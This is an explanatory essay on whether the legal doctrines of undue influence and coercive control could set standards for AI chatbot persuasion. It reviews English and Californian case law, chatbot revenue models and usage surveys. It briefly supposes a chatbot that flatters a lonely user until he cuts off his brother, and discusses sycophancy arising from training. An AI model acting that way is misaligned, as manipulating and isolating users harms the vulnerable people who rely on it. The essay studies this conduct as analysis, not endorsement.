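# Undue influence and coercive control as legal standards for AI persuasion

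## Where the law draws a line between persuasion and abuse

Undue influence is the doctrine that lets a court undo a gift, contract or will that someone obtained through influence the law does not accept. It dates back to at least 1617, when Francis Bacon, then head of England's Court of Chancery, ruled against a woman who had exploited the "simplicity and weakness" of an elderly man. Coercive control is a much newer concept from domestic abuse law. It means a pattern of conduct that takes away a person's freedom within a relationship, often without violence. In both kinds of case, the person who was influenced or controlled usually went along with what happened, and a court has to decide how much weight to give that consent.

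Conversational AI has again raised the question of where persuasion becomes abuse. JCOTS's *AI Chatbots* (2026), a report from the technology commission of Virginia's legislature, found that more than 30 US states introduced almost 100 chatbot bills in 2026 and that 16 states had passed one by the end of July. Most of these laws concern emotional harms, including dependency, which means relying on someone or something else for emotional support, judgment or practical needs in a way that is hard to end. Judges have dealt with similar problems between people for four centuries, and the distinctions they use are easiest to see within a family.

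### Persuasion, manipulation, deception, coercion and duress

Suppose a nephew wants his elderly aunt to sell him her house. He persuades her if he shows her the heating bills and the price of a flat near her doctor, and leaves her to weigh them. He manipulates her if he sulks, visits less and keeps mentioning who drove her to hospital last winter. Everything he says may be true, but she acts out of guilt and the wish to be back in favour. He deceives her if he says a surveyor found cracks in the foundations when no surveyor came. Coercion uses force or threats, and it is not limited to sales. The nephew coerces his aunt if he says he will get rid of her dog unless she stops seeing her sister. In contract law, coercion that produces an agreement is called duress, as when she signs the sale because he has threatened to hit her.

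Manipulation is hard to define. Cohen (2025), in *An Elusive Concept*, places it alongside rational persuasion, deception and coercion, and finds that philosophy still lacks a broad theory of it. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *The Ethics of Manipulation* (2018, revised March 2026) sorts most of the rival definitions into three families, each with its own gap. The first treats manipulation as influence that bypasses a person's reasoning, typically because it is hidden. This fits subliminal advertising well but fits nagging poorly, because nagging is easy to notice. The second treats it as tricking someone into a faulty state of mind, such as a false belief or unwarranted guilt, but peer pressure needs no trick. The third treats it as pressure that falls short of coercion. The standard example is a patient who takes a drug, unconvinced, because the doctor will be upset otherwise.

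In 1978 the philosopher Joel Rudinow combined the accounts by defining manipulation as deceiving someone or playing on a supposed weakness. This definition covers more cases but doesn't explain what deceiving someone and playing on a weakness have in common.

Some writers argue that deliberately choosing how to present a choice is not manipulative, because every choice has to be presented in some way. A surgeon, for example, must describe either a 90% chance of survival or a 10% chance of death. A chatbot's maker could likewise argue that every answer has some tone and some order. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy replies that passengers on a crowded train cannot help bumping into one another, but that this does not excuse a man who uses the crush to shove a rival for a job out of the door. The reply seems right as far as it goes, but it assumes somebody who shoves on purpose. Many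 of the definitions above also describe a person with intentions, which makes them awkward to apply to software.

### What the rules on fraud and duress miss

In another version of the story, the nephew has spent six years paying his aunt's bills, reading her letters and telling her which of them to ignore. One afternoon he suggests that she put the house in his name, and she signs. He has not lied, so she has no claim in fraud, which generally requires a false statement that she relied on. He has not threatened her, so there is no duress. She cannot plead mental incapacity either, because she knows what it means to give away a house. She did not stop to check because she trusted the wrong person, and her trust had the effect that a lie or a threat has in other cases.

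Fraud and duress both require a wrongful act that brings about the agreement. In the aunt's case, the signing was uneventful, and whatever was objectionable had built up over years. Courts therefore look at the relationship. In a relationship of influence, one person trusts, depends on or defers to another so much that courts worry about abuse. If such a relationship leads to a transfer that ordinary motives do not explain, many courts presume undue influence unless the recipient proves that the other person chose freely. The usual proof is that the person received independent advice, meaning advice from someone with no stake in the decision.

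The line is hard to draw because most relationships of trust are harmless and many are good. People are generous to those who look after them, and it is sensible to listen to a relative who understands the paperwork. A rule that undid every gift between people who trust each other would do more harm than the abuse does.

Courts have had to separate persuasion from abuse in four settings. The doctrine of undue influence is most established for gifts and contracts, such as a client's present to her lawyer or a wife's guarantee of her husband's business debts. Courts normally order rescission, which cancels the transaction and returns what changed hands, though they may award money if the property is gone. In disputes over wills, the most important witness, the person who made the will, is dead. A probate court can refuse to give effect to the will, or to the part that the influence produced,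 and the estate then passes under an earlier will or the default rules of inheritance.

Domestic abuse law deals with the partner who holds the bank card, checks the phone and decides which friends may visit. Controlling visits is a form of isolation, which means cutting a person off from others who could give support or a second opinion. Courts can prohibit an abuser from contacting the victim. In England and Wales, Parliament made controlling or coercive behaviour in an intimate or family relationship a crime in 2015, punishable by up to five years in prison. In the cult cases, former members have sued religious groups for compensation, arguing that the groups recruited them by coercive persuasion. In that litigation, the term means systematic pressure said to overcome a recruit's independent judgment.

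How much a court must establish depends on what it can order. It must establish much more to imprison someone than to cancel a gift. A judge can cancel a gift without finding that the recipient meant any harm, because the recipient only has to return what the giver did not give freely.

### How companies build chatbots and earn from them

A chatbot starts as a large language model, a program whose behaviour depends on billions of adjustable numbers. The developer feeds it enormous amounts of text from books, websites and other sources, and adjusts the numbers until the program predicts well which words come next. The resulting model can continue almost any text in almost any tone, but it is not yet a product, so the developer trains it further towards a training objective, the measure on which the model should score well, such as users' approval of its answers. JCOTS traces sycophancy, a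 model's tendency to tell users what they want to hear, to this later training.

Developers give the chatbot its persona at the same stage. They tune the tone of its answers, and written instructions that accompany each conversation can add a name, a character and a manner. According to JCOTS, OpenAI reportedly trains its models to be empathetic and engaging, while Anthropic describes a "warm relationship" with users as a goal but adds that users should not take the relationship for more than it is. The model by itself keeps nothing from one conversation to the next, so the company stores details from earlier chats and supplies them when the user returns, which makes the chatbot seem to know the user. Gabriel, Manzini and colleagues (2024) warned in *The Ethics of Advanced AI Assistants* that natural conversation and close personalisation make an assistant more helpful but also leave people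 open to inappropriate influence.

The deployer is the company that offers the system to users. It may be the model's developer, as with ChatGPT, or a smaller firm that licenses another company's model and adds a character. If a feature harms a user, it matters whether the developer or the deployer chose that feature.

OpenAI's *A milestone in expanding access to AI* (2026) lists its sources of revenue as consumer subscriptions, sales to businesses, fees for use of its models by other software, and advertising. Advertising revenue reached an annual rate of $1 billion in August 2026, less than 200 days after launch. Most users pay nothing. The Chinese news site DoNews, in *ChatGPT AI 周活用户超 12 亿，付费用户超过 1 亿*, relayed a December 2026 Bloomberg report that put ChatGPT's weekly users above 1.2 billion and its paying users above 100 million. According to company terms quoted in Battelle's *First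 Look at OpenAI Ads* (2026), OpenAI chooses adverts based on the topic of the conversation and the user's past chats and responses to adverts. Advertisers see only totals such as views and clicks. Battelle also points out that OpenAI keeps the right to introduce other formats and ways of selling.

It is not obvious how far this income rewards companies for gaining a hold over users. Advertising brings in more money the more people talk. A flat subscription does not, because heavy users cost more in computing than light ones, and the company profits mainly by keeping subscribers from cancelling. Companies therefore gain from attachment under both models, but from long conversations mainly under advertising. JCOTS is also cautious, suggesting only that companies whose revenue depends on engagement may put engagement ahead of safety.

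### How many people use chatbots for advice or company

The figures vary a great deal with the question and with whom the pollsters asked. In the United States, Gottfried, Bishop and colleagues (2026), in *Americans and AI 2026*, surveyed 5,119 adults in February 2026 for the Pew Research Center. About half used chatbots, and about a quarter did so daily. The breakdown in Pew Research Center's *Search and work are the most common uses for chatbots* (2026) shows 20% of all adults asking for medical advice, 10% seeking emotional support or advice, and 4% using chatbots for companionship. (The 14% that JCOTS gives for companionship or emotional support looks like the last two added together, which would count some people twice.)

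British surveys produce higher numbers, partly because some of them leave out people who seldom use the technology. The Oxford Internet Institute's *UK adults increasingly seek emotional support and companionship from AI* (2026) found that 31% of regular users reported seeking personal and emotional support. Of all respondents, 38% said they trust these systems for advice on personal relationships. A later poll of 2,000 British adults for the Social Market Foundation, a think tank, found 21% using chatbots for personal guidance. Of that group, 54% called the chatbot more helpful than family and friends, as Christian Daily International reports in *AI beats family, friends for personal advice among many users*. This matters to a lawyer because people usually get a second opinion from family and friends. But people can find a chatbot helpful without depending on it, and the poll did not measure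 whether they had stopped asking anyone else.

Young people use chatbots most. One in five US adults under 30 gets emotional support from a chatbot (Pew Research Center, *1 in 5 adults under 30 say they get emotional support*, 2026). In a Gallup survey of more than 16,000 people aged 15 to 22 in 16 countries, 68% had asked AI for advice and 33% had used it as a companion (Gault, *Massive New Study Shows How Young People Feel About AI Companions*, 2026). A Common Sense Media survey found that nearly half of children aged 9 to 12 have used a chatbot or AI companion, though that figure includes help with homework (Chatterjee, *Nearly 2 out of 3 teens and tweens use AI chatbots*, 2026). Gottfried and colleagues found that roughly three quarters of Americans aged 65 and over never use a chatbot. Much of the case law on undue influence concerns frail old people with property, but the typical person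 confiding in a chatbot is, for now, younger.

A companion chatbot is a conversational system that a company designs, or a person uses, for an ongoing emotional relationship. Including use in the definition matters because people who seek emotional support from AI mostly go to general-purpose chatbots, and only 5% used one sold for companionship, according to UK government research that JCOTS cites.

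### Three jobs for a legal standard

Suppose a man who lives alone talks to a chatbot every evening for eight months. When he complains about his brother, it agrees that his brother has never understood him. He stops phoning his brother and renews his subscription for another year. A court could use a doctrine such as undue influence to decide a lawsuit over this, a legislature could use its wording in a statute, and a developer could use it to decide what to train against.

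If the man sues, a judge looks back over one relationship, with transcripts, witnesses and a lawyer on each side. A loose word like "undue" is good enough for that, because judges can decide what it means case by case. When the evidence is inconclusive, they rule against the side that has the burden of proof.

Legislatures write laws before the cases arise, so a statute has to specify which products it covers and what companies must stop doing, and a criminal offence has to give fair warning. JCOTS found no useful policy line between "AI companions" and ordinary chatbots that people use for company, and recommends that lawmakers regulate design features instead of content. An inspector can look for a goodbye message written to make the user feel guilty for leaving, for example. The legal scholar Cass Sunstein has gone further and proposed a general right against manipulation, which would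 apply to AI among other things. Unless the statute defined manipulation, courts would have to choose between the definitions that philosophers dispute.

The developer needs a test that human or automated raters can apply to many thousands of conversations with mostly the same results, because training adjusts the model according to their scores. "Did this reply discourage the user from contacting a relative, with no sign that the relative is dangerous?" comes closer to such a test than "Did this reply exploit a relationship of influence?", which is too hard to judge from a transcript that may not show whether the man has other friends or what his brother is really like. The wording has to be more specific than a court's, and any mismatch between what the test measures and what it is meant to prevent does more harm than it would in court, because training pushes the model towards whatever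 scores well.

In one respect, though, the developer's task is easier than the judge's, because nobody loses a house or goes to prison when a model avoids some lawful remarks. It does harm users who needed to hear those remarks, such as the man whose brother really is robbing him.

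## Undue influence over gifts and contracts

An English court can undo a gift or contract for undue influence, which a claimant can prove in two ways. To show actual undue influence, she proves the improper pressure itself. To show presumed undue influence, she proves facts about the relationship and the transaction from which the court will infer an abuse of trust. Both belong to equity, the body of rules that the Court of Chancery developed to correct harsh results in the ordinary courts. The leading modern account is *Royal Bank of Scotland v. Etridge (AP)* (Bingham, Nicholls and colleagues, 2001), decided by the House of Lords, then the United Kingdom's highest court. Lord Nicholls wrote the main opinion.

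### Actual and presumed undue influence

Actual undue influence covers unlawful threats and other open pressure, and today it overlaps heavily with duress. The claimant bears the whole burden of proof. She does not need to show an earlier relationship with the other party, as Ridge notes in *The Equitable Doctrine of Undue Influence*, a study of gifts made out of religious faith. She also does not need to show that she got a bad deal, although most claimants did.

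To raise the presumption, the claimant first has to prove a relationship of influence. Lord Nicholls declined to sum up such relationships in a single word, because trust, reliance, dependence and vulnerability each describe only some of the cases.

For a few relationships the claimant only has to prove that the relationship existed. Courts then presume that one party had influence over the other, and allow no evidence to the contrary:

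- parent over child
- guardian over ward
- trustee over beneficiary
- solicitor over client
- medical adviser over patient
- religious adviser over follower, though Ridge finds that modern courts usually examine the particular relationship instead

Courts presume influence in these relationships, but they do not presume that anyone abused it. Husband and wife are not on the list, because it is not strange for a wife to give her husband a large gift out of affection. In relationships that are not on the list, the claimant has to prove the influence from the facts. Courts have found it between a nephew and his elderly aunt, a secretary-companion and her elderly employer, and a company's owner and a junior employee who pledged her flat to secure the company's overdraft. A bank does not normally have such influence over its customer.

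The claimant must also point to a transaction that calls for an explanation. Under a test from 1887, a gift meets this requirement if it is too large to be explained by friendship, family ties, charity or other ordinary motives. Lord Nicholls observed that without this requirement, a child's Christmas present to a parent would be suspect until the parent proved otherwise, and people would rightly ridicule the law.

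Once the claimant has proved both things, the recipient has to show that the giver acted freely or, in another judge's version, "only after full, free and informed thought about it". Independent advice does not always prove this. In *Inche Noriah v Shaik Allie Bin Omar* (1929), an old woman gave her nephew almost everything she owned after an honest and independent lawyer had explained the deed to her. The court undid the gift because the lawyer did not know that it was almost all her property and had not told her that she could leave it to her nephew by will instead. Even good advice may not be enough, because a person can fully understand a gift and still be unable to refuse to make it. The recipient needs stronger evidence when the giver stands to lose more.

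These rules apply to gifts and contracts that people make in their lifetimes. Wills follow different ones.

### Allcard v Skinner

The 1887 test comes from the Court of Appeal's decision in *Allcard v. Skinner*. Miss Allcard admired the preaching of the Reverend Mr Nihill, a Church of England clergyman, who became her confessor. She joined the Sisters of the Poor, a sisterhood he ran with Miss Skinner, its Lady Superior, for charitable work in London. Members took vows of poverty and obedience, and Miss Allcard transferred all her assets to Miss Skinner to keep the vow of poverty. Another rule was that "the voice of thy Superior is the voice of God", and members promised not to seek outside advice without Miss Skinner's consent.

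The sisterhood spent most of the money on its charitable work, and Miss Allcard helped to spend it. In 1879 she left and became a Roman Catholic. Her first Catholic director talked her out of reclaiming the money, but in 1885 she sued for its return.

The trial judge, Mr Justice Kekewich, found against her and held that she had been a free agent. The Spectator reported in February 1887 that she was unusually intelligent, had taken good (though not legal) advice, had signed cheques for years and knew exactly what she had done.

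The Court of Appeal agreed that Mr Nihill and Miss Skinner had not deceived Miss Allcard, had put no pressure on her beyond that of the vows and rules, and had kept nothing for themselves. It still held that a presumption of undue influence arose, because she had submitted completely to Miss Skinner's authority and had then given her everything. The sisterhood could not rebut the presumption, since its own rule had kept outside advisers away. Kekewich had guessed that she would have rejected any such advice as a temptation of the devil. Lord Justice Lindley answered that an independent person could have told her that her promise to give was not legally binding and that she would not get the property back if she left, and nobody could know what she would have done then.

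She still lost, because she waited too long to sue. A gift made under undue influence stands unless the giver asks a court to undo it, and she must ask within a reasonable time of escaping the influence. Miss Allcard had escaped Miss Skinner's influence in 1879, but she considered a claim, decided against it and let about six years pass. Lindley and Lord Justice Bowen took this as acceptance of the gifts. They would have returned at least part of the property if she had sued promptly. The third judge, Lord Justice Cotton, would have allowed part of her claim despite the delay.

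### A recipient who meant no harm

The sisterhood could have foreseen trouble because it wrote the rule against outside advice, but Susan Osborn had no rules and no plan. In 1998 she came across a neighbour, a retired teacher named Dennis Pritler, clinging to the railings outside a supermarket in Essex. She helped him home and began to do his shopping. That summer she found him collapsed under his kitchen table, and after his hospital stay she gave him two meals a day.

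In September 1999, when he was in hospital again, he told her to cash in his investments and keep the money. She and her son, a former bank branch manager, added up the investments at her house. They came to £297,005, nearly 92% of his liquid assets, and selling them exposed him to tax of almost £50,000. He died that November without a will, and a cousin sued for the estate.

In *Hammond v Osborn & Anor*, the Court of Appeal set aside Mr Pritler's gift to Mrs Osborn. The trial judge had believed her account that the gift was his own idea, that he had raised it several times over the previous year and that she had done nothing to encourage him. But Nourse (2002) explained that Mr Pritler could not have given the matter informed thought, because she had never told him how much he was giving away, how little he would have left or what tax he would owe, and nobody else had advised him. Her lawyer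 argued that blameless conduct should rebut the presumption of undue influence. Nourse replied that it would not be enough, because courts step in to protect relationships of trust whether or not the recipient did anything wrong.

He did not strictly need to go so far. After the death, Mrs Osborn had twice falsely told the family's solicitor that she held no papers relating to the estate, and Nourse refused to call her conduct unimpeachable. But Lord Justice Ward, who agreed with the result, was "quite prepared to accept" that she had done nothing reprehensible.

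The two judges also differed in emphasis. Nourse focused on what Mr Pritler did not know and might have learned from a frank conversation about the figures. Ward adopted a textbook's statement that the problem in such cases is a lack of independence, which understanding the gift does not solve.

### Impaired consent or exploitation

Legal scholars disagree about why courts undo these transactions. Peter Birks and Chin Nyuk Yin argued in 1995 that courts do so because the giver depended on the recipient so heavily that her consent was impaired. On their view, even an innocent recipient has to return the gift. Rick Bigwood replied the next year that courts intervene because the recipient exploited the relationship, or at least failed to protect someone who relied on him.

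*Allcard* and *Hammond* support Birks and Chin's view. So do two Australian cases that Ridge describes, and the courts set aside the gifts in both. In *Quek v Beggs* (1990), a dying woman gave most of her property to her Baptist pastor, who seems to have shared her belief that God had asked her to. In a 2002 case, a pregnant mother of two gave her farm to the Hare Krishna movement, and the judge found that nobody had tried to take advantage of her.

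The language of *Etridge* favours Bigwood's view. Lord Nicholls wrote that undue influence means that someone "misused" influence, and that the presumption is only a way of proving it. In his view, a person who relies on the presumption successfully has shown that the recipient preferred his own interests and behaved unfairly. If that is right, a recipient who could prove that he behaved well ought to win. A year later, Nourse read the passage to mean that courts presume unfair behaviour until the recipient proves that the giver was free, so a court can believe that Mrs Osborn was kind and still treat her, in law, as someone who took advantage.

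Neither theory fits all the rules. If impaired consent were the whole explanation, small gifts from a dependent person should fail as readily as large ones, but courts leave them alone unless someone proves actual misuse. Exploitation alone does not explain why Miss Skinner did not win outright. A modest version of Bigwood's view comes closest. On this view, anyone who accepts a large gift from a person who depends on him must make sure that she gets outside advice, and he is at fault if he does not, however kind his motives. The judge in the Hare Krishna case said almost exactly this about the movement's two representatives. Bowen had similarly described the rule in *Allcard* as a "fetter placed on the conscience of the recipient". This is a weak kind of fault, though, and few people in Mrs Osborn's position would know that they had such a duty.

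### When a bank is put on inquiry

The person who exerts the influence is not always the one who benefits from the contract. For example, a husband wants a loan for his business, and the bank wants the family home as security. His wife, who owns half the house, has to agree to stand surety, promising to answer for his debt. If he bullies or misleads her into signing, she can undo the arrangement against him, but that does little to help her when the bank wants to sell the house.

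In *Barclays Bank v O'Brien*, the House of Lords first protected wives whose husbands had misled them into signing mortgages. Mr O'Brien had told his wife that a mortgage for his company's overdraft was limited to £60,000 and would last three weeks. When the overdraft passed £154,000, the bank tried to enforce the mortgage in full. The judges limited the bank to £60,000 because it should have realised that he might have misled her and had taken no steps to reduce that risk.

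*Etridge*, which combined eight appeals, turned this into a general rule. A bank is "put on inquiry" whenever one person offers to stand surety for another's debts and their relationship is not commercial. The phrase is misleading, as Lord Nicholls admitted, because the bank does not have to inquire into anything. It cannot measure how much a particular wife trusts her husband, and most wives would resent the attempt. What it must do is make sure that she learns what she is risking:

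1. It writes to her directly, tells her that it needs a solicitor's confirmation that she has received an explanation, and warns her that she will then be unable to dispute the documents.
2. It asks her to choose the solicitor, who may be her husband's.
3. It sends the solicitor the financial details, including the husband's existing debts and the terms of the new loan, and passes on any suspicion that he has misled her.
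4. It waits for the solicitor's written confirmation before it goes ahead.

The solicitor must see the wife without her husband and explain in plain language that she could lose her home or go bankrupt, and that the choice is hers. The solicitor cannot veto her decision, even a foolish one, and should refuse to act only if someone is very obviously wronging her. A bank that follows these steps can enforce the guarantee even if the husband did use undue influence, but it risks losing its security if it skips them.

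Couples who borrow jointly do not trigger the rule, because both stand to gain from the loan. That left open whether the rule applies when a loan is partly for both of them and partly for one. Catherine Waller-Edwards met a builder, Nicholas Bishop, in 2011, when she was emotionally vulnerable. She owned a house worth about £600,000, with no mortgage, and had £150,000 in savings. He persuaded her to exchange both for a house he was building. In 2013 the couple remortgaged it. The bank lent £384,000 and believed that most of this would repay an existing mortgage and buy another property, but it knew that £39,500 would clear Mr Bishop's car loan and credit card. In fact, £142,000 went to his former wife. The couple separated, the payments stopped, and the bank sued for possession.

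The trial judge found that Mr Bishop had used undue influence throughout. He and two higher courts nevertheless sided with the bank, reasoning that the loan as a whole was joint and that only about a tenth of it paid Mr Bishop's own debts. The Supreme Court unanimously reversed them. Simler (2025), in *Waller-Edwards v One Savings Bank Plc*, held that a bank is put on inquiry if it can see that any more than trivial part of a non-commercial loan will pay one borrower's debts. She reasoned that the bank's duties are all or nothing, so their trigger should be too, and that adding joint borrowing to a guarantee does not make the guarantee any safer. Nor did it matter that Ms Waller-Edwards might have ridden in the car, because she had still taken on a debt that was not hers and received nothing in return. The court left the remedy for the parties to agree or for a lower court to decide.

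### Whether the advice has become box-ticking

Lawyers for the wives in *Etridge* told the House of Lords that the legal advice given to wives was often "perfunctory in the extreme", that the banks knew this, and that the system was a charade. Lord Nicholls partly agreed. He called the quality of the advice the most disturbing feature of some of the appeals and set the minimum content described above, hoping to improve it.

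The incentives did not change much. The bank needs the solicitor's letter and may rely on it unless it knows, or ought to realise, that the advice was inadequate. Otherwise, a wife who received poor advice can sue the solicitor, but that will not save the house. The House of Lords also let the husband's solicitor advise her, mainly to save money, though it acknowledged that some wives will not speak freely to him.

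Rowan (2025), in *Economic abuse, the bank, and the devil in the detail*, criticised the Court of Appeal's decision in the Waller-Edwards case as a missed chance to reconsider what banks owe to victims of economic abuse. In a passage that Simler quoted, Rowan also pointed to research showing that many banks now demand legal advice even for commercial guarantees, where the law does not require it. Banks seem to do this more to protect their security than out of concern for the people who sign. Simler's reasons for a simple rule would not reassure a critic either, since one was that bank staff can follow it without exercising judgment.

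A more basic objection is that advice corrects only misunderstanding. A wife who is afraid of her husband may understand everything the solicitor says and sign anyway. Bingham and colleagues expected the procedure to remove almost all of the risk that a husband had misled his wife, but only to reduce the risk that he had coerced her. They argued, fairly, that a real investigation of every marriage would be intrusive, expensive and usually pointless. But Simler cited no evidence on how often the advice changes anyone's decision, and without it nobody can tell how much protection borrowers get for what they pay.

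### Overpersuasion in California

American courts also undo transactions that abuse a relationship of trust, but a California case gave them a test for pressure applied over a matter of hours. On 10 June 1964 police arrested Donald Odorizzi, a primary school teacher, on charges of homosexual activity, which was then a crime. He resigned the next day. The charges were dismissed in July, but the school district refused to take him back, and he sued to cancel his resignation.

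The trial court dismissed the claim without hearing evidence, but the appeal court reversed that decision in *Odorizzi v. Bloomfield School District* (Fleming, 1966). It held that the alleged facts did not amount to duress, because the officials had threatened only what the district was legally entitled to do. They could, however, amount to undue influence, which the court described as persuasion that "overcomes the will without convincing the judgment". The weaker party must be unusually susceptible, for which exhaustion or distress can be enough, and the stronger party must apply excessive pressure, or "overpersuasion". The court listed seven signs of overpersuasion, all of which were present in Mr Odorizzi's account.

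| Sign of overpersuasion | What Mr Odorizzi alleged |
|---|---|
| Discussion at an unusual or inappropriate time | The officials came just after his arrest, police questioning and release on bail, when he had not slept for 40 hours |
| Completion in an unusual place | They came to his apartment |
| Insistence on finishing at once | They told him to resign immediately |
| Extreme emphasis on the consequences of delay | They said that the district would otherwise dismiss him and publicise the case |
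| Several persuaders against one person | The district superintendent and the school principal came together |
| No adviser for the weaker party | He faced them alone |
| Claims that there is no time to consult a lawyer or financial adviser | They said that there was no time to consult a lawyer |

No single sign is essential, but several together may make the persuasion excessive. The officials had also assured him that they had his best interests at heart. The appeal concerned only whether he had a case to argue, so the court assumed that his account was true, and he still had to prove it at trial.

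The signs are specific enough for a witness to confirm or deny, unlike "ascendancy" or "trust and confidence", but they work badly for slow influence. Miss Allcard gave her money over years and Mr Pritler thought about his gift for months, and nobody told either of them to hurry. Of the seven signs, only the lack of an outside adviser clearly fits both cases. California's Civil Code separately covers the abuse of a confidential relationship, so a court there can deal with cases like theirs without the overpersuasion test.

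## Undue influence over wills and older people

English courts do not presume undue influence over a will, although they can for a lifetime gift. Anyone who challenges a will on this ground has to prove coercion, even though the person who made it is dead and cannot testify. Mr Odorizzi, by contrast, could tell a court what the officials had said to him in his apartment.

### Why English courts require coercion

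Part of the explanation is that a gift makes the giver poorer at once, while a will takes effect only at death and its maker, the testator, can revoke it at any time before then. The people with the most influence over a testator are also usually the ones who inherit, because the affection that gives a wife or a son influence also leads people to leave them money. A presumption of undue influence based on closeness would therefore put ordinary wills in doubt. Lord Penzance, a Victorian probate judge, accepted that a parent, husband or lawyer could lawfully use this natural influence to obtain a legacy, as long as the testator understood the will and remained a free agent.

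Sir James Wilde, later Lord Penzance, set out the test for undue influence in *Hall v Hall* (1868). The testator was sane, and the person accused of influencing him was his wife. Wilde told the jury that persuasion and appeals to affection, gratitude or pity were all legitimate. Pressure was unlawful if it was enough to "overpower the volition without convincing the judgment", a phrase that the California court in *Odorizzi* echoed a century later. Nobody had to use or threaten force, because a testator might give in for peace and quiet. The jury rejected the will. The Pall Mall Gazette's *Undue Influence* took the verdict to mean that a wife's nagging counted as undue influence.

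In *Wingrove v Wingrove* (1885), Sir James Hannen said that undue influence over a will required coercion. Even immoral persuasion was lawful if the testator came to truly want to make the gift. It became undue influence only if the testator, if free to speak, would have said, "this is not my wish, but I must do it". Very little pressure could have that effect on a dying person, who might agree to anything to stop the talking. The challenger had to prove that someone had the power to dominate the testator and had used it, and that the will was the result.

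The Court of Appeal's *Rita Rea v Remo Rea & Ors* (2024) shows how hard that is. Anna Rea, a divorced mother of four in south London, had a heart attack in 2009. Her daughter Rita moved in and looked after her until Anna died in 2016, aged 85. Anna's 1986 will had divided everything equally among her children. In November 2015, days after two of her sons stopped helping with her care, she instructed a solicitor to prepare a new will. It left Rita the house, Anna's only substantial asset.

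The trial judge found undue influence and gave eight reasons. These included Anna's frailty and her dependence on Rita, who had a forceful personality, had booked the solicitor and had sat in on the first meeting. Neither woman had told the brothers about the will, and Rita had also given untrue evidence about how it came about.

The Court of Appeal reversed the decision. Lord Justice Newey found that the eight reasons fitted gratitude or lawful persuasion at least as well as coercion. Anna's dependency might have made it easier for Rita to coerce her, but it was not evidence that Rita had done so, and six years of care gave Anna a good reason to reward her. The solicitor and Anna's doctor, both of whom the trial judge believed, had seen no sign of coercion. Anna had turned down several of Rita's suggestions and had changed the draft at a meeting that Rita did not attend. Newey held that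 coercion must be more probable than any other explanation. He added that courts can usually start by treating it as unlikely, because people who hope to inherit are more likely to rely on affection or persuasion.

If Anna had given Rita the house during her lifetime, Anna's dependency and the size of the gift would probably have raised a presumption of undue influence, and Rita would have had to rebut it.

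Challengers sometimes win. The Gazette's *Wills and undue influence* describes a case in which the judge struck down the will of a Mrs Jones "notwithstanding the high burden". Her daughter Ceri denied helping to prepare it, despite evidence that she had. Afterwards Ceri distanced her mother further from relatives, friends, social workers and the police. No lawyer or doctor had been involved who could vouch for Mrs Jones's wishes, whereas Anna Rea had told both a solicitor and a doctor what she wanted while Rita was out of the room.

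### What the Law Commission proposed

The Law Commission, the public body that recommends law reform in England and Wales, thinks undue influence over a will is too hard to prove. In 2017 it suggested that wills follow an adapted version of the rules for lifetime gifts, according to Today's Wills and Probate. A challenger would first have had to prove a relationship of influence, though the court would have presumed one in some cases, such as when a will left a gift to the testator's solicitor.

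The Law Commission's final recommendation, in *Modernising Wills Law* (2025), is narrower. The Commission concluded that undue influence is too hard to prove because it usually happens in private and the influencer is often someone close to the testator. When courts have only circumstantial evidence, they tend to conclude that the persuasion was legitimate.

Clause 15 of the Law Commission's draft bill would let a court find undue influence where there are "reasonable grounds to suspect" it, unless it is disproved on the balance of probabilities. The court would have to consider the suspected influencer's conduct, any relationship of influence and the circumstances in which the testator made the will. The clause keeps the definition from *Hall v Hall* almost word for word, so it would shift the burden of proof without changing what counts as coercion. Under this clause, the judge in *Rea*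 could probably have required Rita to explain her conduct, though the solicitor's and doctor's evidence might still have won her the case.

The proposal is not yet law. On 30 June 2026, the courts minister Sarah Sackman told MPs that the government was still considering the report and would respond "in due course" (Hansard, *Modernising Wills*, 2026). British Columbia already has a similar rule. Once a challenger there has shown a relationship of dependency, the person defending the will must disprove undue influence (Hull & Hull, *Law Commission Recommends Reversing the Onus of Proof for Undue Influence*, 2025).

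### California's four factors

American courts took the doctrine from England in the 1800s, but most states now make it easier for challengers by presuming undue influence in some cases. *The New Undue Influence*, by Horton and Weisbord, explains that the challenger must first prove a confidential relationship between the testator and the suspected influencer, plus suspicious circumstances surrounding the gift. The influencer's side must then disprove undue influence. A relationship automatically counts as confidential if it carries a fiduciary duty, which is a legal duty to act in another person's interest rather than one's own. Otherwise the challenger has to reconstruct the relationship from evidence, usually after the testator has died.

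California's underlying test can still sound like the English one. Wachtel's *50 State Undue Influence Project* quotes a 2002 California Supreme Court decision that required pressure "amounting in effect to coercion destroying the testator's free agency". Since 2014, however, California has also had a statutory definition, in section 15610.70 of its Welfare and Institutions Code. Quinn and Heisler's *Undue Influence* (2019) traces the definition's background to a 2010 study that compared legal and social-services writing on undue influence and coercive persuasion. Both covered the victim's characteristics, the influencer's power, the tactics and an unfair outcome.

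The statute, as reproduced in FindLaw's *California Code, Welfare and Institutions Code*, defines undue influence as "excessive persuasion" that overcomes a person's free will and "results in inequity". Courts must consider four factors:

1. **The victim's vulnerability.** Evidence can include age, illness, impaired thinking, emotional distress, isolation or dependency, and whether the influencer knew or should have known about it.
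2. **The influencer's apparent authority.** Examples are a fiduciary, relative, care provider, doctor, lawyer, spiritual adviser or expert.
3. **The tactics used.**
4. **The fairness of the result.** Courts can look at the economic consequences for the victim, any departure from earlier intentions, the value of what the victim gave compared with what they received, and the length and nature of the relationship.

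The listed tactics include isolating someone by controlling "the victim's interactions with others, access to information, or sleep", and the "use of affection, intimidation, or coercion". Where someone's property rights change, the tactics also include starting the change, "use of haste or secrecy in effecting those changes", choosing an inappropriate time or place, and claiming expertise. Several of these resemble the *Odorizzi* signs, but affection and control over a person's contacts can also work slowly.

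Wilde told the jury in *Hall v Hall* that appeals to affection were legitimate, while the California statute lists affection alongside intimidation. The two can be reconciled because the statute treats affection only as evidence, and the challenger must still show that someone overcame the victim's free will. An unfair result is not enough by itself either. *Cal. Prob. Code § 86* (2013) applies the statute's definition to wills, supplementing the judges' older test without replacing it. The definition does not specify how much weight courts should give each factor.

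### What happened in almost 7,000 California cases

Under the older law, someone who put pressure on a testator had little to lose, because a successful lawsuit would only take away the inheritance and perhaps add some legal costs. California changed this in three ways, which Horton and Weisbord call the "new undue influence". It presumes undue influence in gifts to certain people, such as caregivers and the lawyer who drafted the document. It allows civil lawsuits for elder abuse by undue influence. It also allows courts to order a person who used undue influence in bad faith to pay double damages and the challenger's legal fees.

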